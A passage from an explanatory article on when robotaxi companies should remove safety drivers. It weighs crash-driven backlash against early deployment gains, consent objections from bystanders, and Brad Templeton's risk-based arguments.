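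Learning from mistakes on the road is also dangerous. Thirumalai, Waymo's software chief, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car has no button to refresh a bad answer. "You have to deal with the consequences of it," he said.

### When a crash costs more time than early release gained

An early crash can delay the technology if the public or regulators turn against it. Suppose removing the driver early brings full-scale use forward by six months but also creates a 10% chance of a crash that delays it by three years. The expected delay is 3.6 months, so early removal still gains 2.4 months on average. If the chance of such a crash is above one in six, early removal loses time on average. At 20%, for example, the expected delay is 7.2 months.

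So far, setbacks have mostly hurt the company that caused them. Uber stopped all its testing after the death of Elaine Herzberg, although Templeton says other companies were affected too. Cruise never recovered from its 2023 crash, but within a year Waymo's ridership in California was climbing steeply. Nobody can tell whether it would have climbed sooner without Cruise's failure.

Hubbard estimates that Waymo's California rides averaged 288,000 a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, before recovering in September. He thinks Waymo's own freeway pause may explain this modest dip, but he cannot confirm this from the data. The November ban could last longer than the pause.

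A national ban, which Senator Josh Hawley has called for, would do far more harm. Templeton expects the strongest reaction if a driverless car kills a pedestrian, especially a child, in a way that looks preventable. This is a reason to fix faults around schools first, even faults that have hurt nobody. A company has less reason than the public to worry about a ban, because it bears only its own share of the loss if the whole industry stops.

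Driver assistance seems less exposed to backlash. Templeton noted in 2018 that several deaths involving Autopilot had not slowed Tesla's sales, and FSD's daily mileage doubled in the first four months of 2026 during federal investigations. People may be more forgiving when they can blame a driver, even if the risk is no lower.

### Different people are harmed and saved

Adding up lives can hide that early deployment may harm one group to help another. A cyclist killed by a robotaxi in 2026 gains nothing from safer roads in 2036. An anonymous reader of Templeton's essay argued that it is wrong to risk one person's life without their permission, even to save a hundred others.

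Templeton accepts that most people judge harm they cause more harshly than harm they fail to prevent. He compares driverless cars to new medicines, where he believes slow approval leads to far more deaths than it prevents. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a patient who takes a new drug bears most of the risk, while a robotaxi also endangers people who never chose to ride in it.

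He replies that people should judge the risk a company imposes, not only the death that results. Everyone who drives to a party in bad weather endangers other people for a trivial reason. Truck drivers kill about 4,000 people a year on the job, he says, and society accepts this for convenient shipping. A company that slightly raises the danger for a short time to reduce it greatly later has a better reason than either.

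The risk from his imaginary car, which kills 100 people in 100 million miles, can look small to each person. If it were spread evenly across the 11.3 million residents of Waymo's service areas, each would have about one chance in 113,000 of being killed. An average American's yearly chance of dying in traffic is about one in 8,500, so the car would raise it by less than 8%. But the car would still kill 100 people, and those who walk or cycle on the busiest robotaxi streets would face much more than the average risk.

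Like the objection about consent, this one matters most before a company has crash data showing that its cars are safer for everyone around them, particularly if it could have learned just as fast with a safety driver. Templeton would discourage that kind of needless risk too. He also suggests making companies pay more for injuring bystanders than for injuring willing passengers, which would give them a financial reason to protect people who gain nothing from the ride.
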